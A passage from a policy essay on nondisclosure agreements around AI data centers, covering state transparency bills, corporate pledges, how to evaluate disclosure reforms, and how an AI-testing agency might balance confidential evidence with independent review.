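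Other states have made less progress. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced similar bills, but only Delaware's had passed a legislature by late August, largely because business groups opposed the bills.

Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* reports that Pennsylvania's order also takes AI data centers out of the state's fast-track permit program and requires more disclosure and community involvement. The order would stop a cabinet secretary from signing another agreement like the one with Amazon, but townships and counties, which usually control zoning, could still sign their own. Two bills could fill that gap. One, which was waiting in a Senate committee in August, would ban NDAs for all public agencies. The other would give a tax exemption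 only to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs. According to Huangpu, the state House passed it 171–31 and it then went to the Senate.

North Dakota's bill, as written, has the strongest penalties. An agency that signs a forbidden NDA could be fined up to $1,000, which is trivial for a project worth billions. But the agency couldn't give the project a permit, rezoning or tax break, and developers would have to declare under penalty of perjury that they had no such agreement. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026), with the amendments proposed on September 1, would expire on June 30, 2027.

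One of those amendments would allow NDAs for information that state law already treats as confidential. Governor Kelly Armstrong supported it because the state-owned Bank of North Dakota needs private information from companies that want loans. He also argued that it made no sense to punish a company because an official had broken the law (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). Both points are fair, but the exception could undo much of the ban. If an agency can call water use a trade secret, as The Dalles did, it could still sign an NDA to hide it. The AI Now Institute's *Transparency* recommends that states prevent this by declaring that water, energy, noise, tax breaks and company names are never trade secrets.

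Speakers at the same hearing disagreed about how much a short NDA matters. The bill's sponsor said people near Harwood had learned of Applied Digital's data center only six weeks before the company planned to break ground. An Applied Digital executive said its NDA had lasted about six weeks, while the company worked out whether the project was viable, and ended when permitting began. Both statements could be true, because a brief NDA can still use up most of the time residents would have had before construction if the company moves quickly afterward.

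The companies' pledges cover many more places than any state law. Amazon at first declined to match Microsoft's pledge but reversed that decision days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the use of nondisclosure agreements, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). OpenAI followed in the week of the midterm elections.

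The pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Saxena reports that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements its partners signed with a state economic development agency. Microsoft's promise concerns local governments, so it might not stop the company from signing with a state agency. These gaps are serious because shell companies, developers and state agencies have often handled the early stages of a project, as Ryan Companies did for Google in Pine Island.

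Even where no NDA exists, someone has to make the documents easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, spent months looking for community benefit agreements, contracts in which a data center developer promises a town things like noise limits or money for public works, and found eight. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* lists only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, as both fully executed and publicly posted, and that contract leaves much of the substance to later plans. FAS could get some of the others only through records requests. A town can meet every formal requirement and still leave people uninformed. This fits the Portuguese finding that formal procedures matter less to people than real participation, though that finding is weak.

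### Disclosure under pressure

Most of these reforms followed public anger, so residents may reasonably give officials little credit for them. In the earlier example, a resident thinks there is a 60% chance that her council is trustworthy. Suppose that without public pressure, 40% of trustworthy councils would publish a data center's water use, but only 10% of untrustworthy ones would. If hers publishes it, her trust should rise to about 86%. After a scandal, perhaps 80% of trustworthy councils and 70% of untrustworthy ones would publish it, so her trust should rise only to about 63%. If a law makes every council publish the figure, she learns nothing about whether hers is trustworthy, and her trust stays at 60%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

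The advantage of a legal requirement is that she doesn't need to trust the council as much, because she can read the water figure whether or not its members are honest. If the figures keep proving accurate, she may come to trust the system of rules even though she still dislikes the people in office. That might be the more useful kind of trust for AI oversight, since the agency would have different staff but could have similar rules.

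One historical case suggests that openness to outsiders may restore some trust. After the law forced the Department of Energy to let outside regulators into its weapons sites, confidence in the department recovered somewhat among people who dealt with the cleanup there, although the cleanup itself may explain the change.

But a reform may do nothing for people who are angry about a project if it comes too late to affect that project. More than 75 opponents of Project Blue attended the meeting at which the supervisors adopted the new policy for future projects. Almost all who spoke wanted the board to stop the data center, and some asked it to get out of the land sale. None of the supervisors answered these comments directly, though Jennifer Allen thanked people for coming. Rex Scott, a supervisor who had voted for the sale, said the opposition "didn't cause me to reconsider" his support.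 A resident who left that meeting could have concluded that the county had learned from its mistake, or that it would share more information but still give residents no way to reject a project.

Nobody appears to have evaluated any of these reforms. Pima County's has been in force for about 15 months, and the others are much newer. The county's critics and defenders are both guessing about how its reform has affected trust.

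### Testing a reform

Governments are adopting disclosure rules at different times, so researchers could evaluate the rules by surveying residents of many towns every six months and comparing towns that have just adopted a rule with towns that haven't yet. Suppose trust in the council rises from 40% to 46% in the adopting towns and from 42% to 45% in the others over the same period. The estimated effect is then 6 − 3, or 3 percentage points. Researchers should avoid using towns that adopted a rule years ago as the comparison, because the rule may still be changing trust there.

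The method assumes that trust in both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. That is doubtful here, because councils tend to adopt rules after a scandal, when trust is unusually low and might have recovered anyway. A statewide law helps because it also applies to counties that had no scandal. If Delaware's bill takes effect, researchers could compare its residents with people just across the border in Maryland. A state could provide an even better test by phasing in a 90-day rule over three years and drawing lots to decide which counties go first.

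Companies may also act before a rule takes effect. In June 2026 Arizona's governor signed a law suspending tax breaks for data centers, and developers filed 113 applications in the roughly two weeks before it took effect, according to Arizona Luminaria. If developers similarly hurry to sign NDAs before a ban, secrecy will peak just before it begins, and comparisons with that period will make the ban look more effective than it is. To avoid this, researchers would need surveys from well before anyone proposed the ban.

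Many residents won't hear about a new disclosure policy until a project is proposed, so a survey of every adopting town would mostly measure people the policy hadn't affected. A better study would compare towns that received a proposal after adopting the policy with towns that received one before adopting it. For each project, researchers should record separately whether officials published the facts, explained their reasons, opened the process and disclosed in time for a vote, so that a town doesn't count as open just for putting a blacked-out contract online.

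The study would have to be large. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, in line with Wang and Guan's average, researchers would need about 930 people per group if everyone's answers were independent. But neighbors hear the same news, so their answers tend to be similar. With 50 people per town and a typical correlation of 0.03 between answers from the same town, each group would need about 2,300 people in 46 towns. Interviewing the same people before and after would reduce the number needed.

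The survey would reveal little about AI oversight unless it included questions on the subject. Besides trust in the council, researchers should measure trust in the state government and support for a specific agency that tests AI models, with the agency's costs and secrecy rules described to respondents. They should also measure support for the data center, since Petersen's results suggest it could fall while trust rises.

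### Secrets worth keeping

Some information should stay secret even under a strict disclosure rule, such as real trade secrets and the layout of a data center's security systems. Secrecy can also protect the public, because a city that has to publish its opening offer will probably get a worse price. One proposed amendment discussed at the North Dakota hearing would have let a city that owns its electric utility negotiate privately with a large customer, as private utilities and cooperatives already can.

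Officials can disclose that an NDA exists, what kinds of information it covers, why, and when it ends, without revealing the information itself. De Fine Licht's experiments suggest that people accept decisions made in private more readily if somebody explains them afterward, and an end date gives people reason to expect that explanation. The agreements in Coweta and Beaver Dam hid even the NDA or the project. Such clauses make an ordinary business secret look like a conspiracy when it comes out.

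### Confidential evidence in AI oversight

A body that tests AI models would have to keep more secrets than a county does when it considers a data center. Publishing how it got a model to help design a pathogen would give others instructions, and publishing its test questions would let developers train models to answer them. It would also see companies' unreleased products and unfixed security weaknesses. Disclosure alone therefore can't make such a body trustworthy the way publishing a data center's water use can settle an argument about water.

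An outside reviewer can partly take the public's place by reading what a company withholds. Suppose an AI company publishes a report concluding that its new model is safe to release, but leaves out some test results because they are too sensitive. The company lets an independent reviewer read them in confidence, and she announces that she agrees with the conclusion but that the missing results make the company's safeguards look weaker than the public report does.

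Readers still wouldn't know the missing results, but they would know which way those results point, which they couldn't have learned from the company's report. A reviewer who only ever confirmed the company's account would be much less useful, because people couldn't tell whether the reviewer agreed or was just being polite.

Such an arrangement would replace trust in the company with trust in the reviewer, whom most people would never have heard of. It would also depend on the company's cooperation, since a company that disliked one review could refuse the next unless the law required it. The reviewer's methods might also miss a danger. What Batteux and colleagues found about officials who sound too certain suggests that she should say so, but she couldn't offer more certainty than the science supports.

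Counties could borrow the idea. If the study in Boyce really contained trade secrets, the town could have let residents choose an engineer to sign an NDA, read the full study, and report whether its conclusion was sound. Residents would be more likely to believe an expert they had picked than one the developer brought. For AI, a legislature could give a similar role to scientists whom no developer pays, and give them a legal right to see the evidence and publish any disagreement.

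An AI agency could be open about its standards while keeping its evidence confidential. Before it tests anything, it could publish the kinds of results that would lead it to block a model, and take public comments while those standards can still change. When it blocks or approves a model, it could explain which standard was at issue and what its tests can't detect. The public would still have to take the test results on trust, but it would have had a say in what counts as failing.
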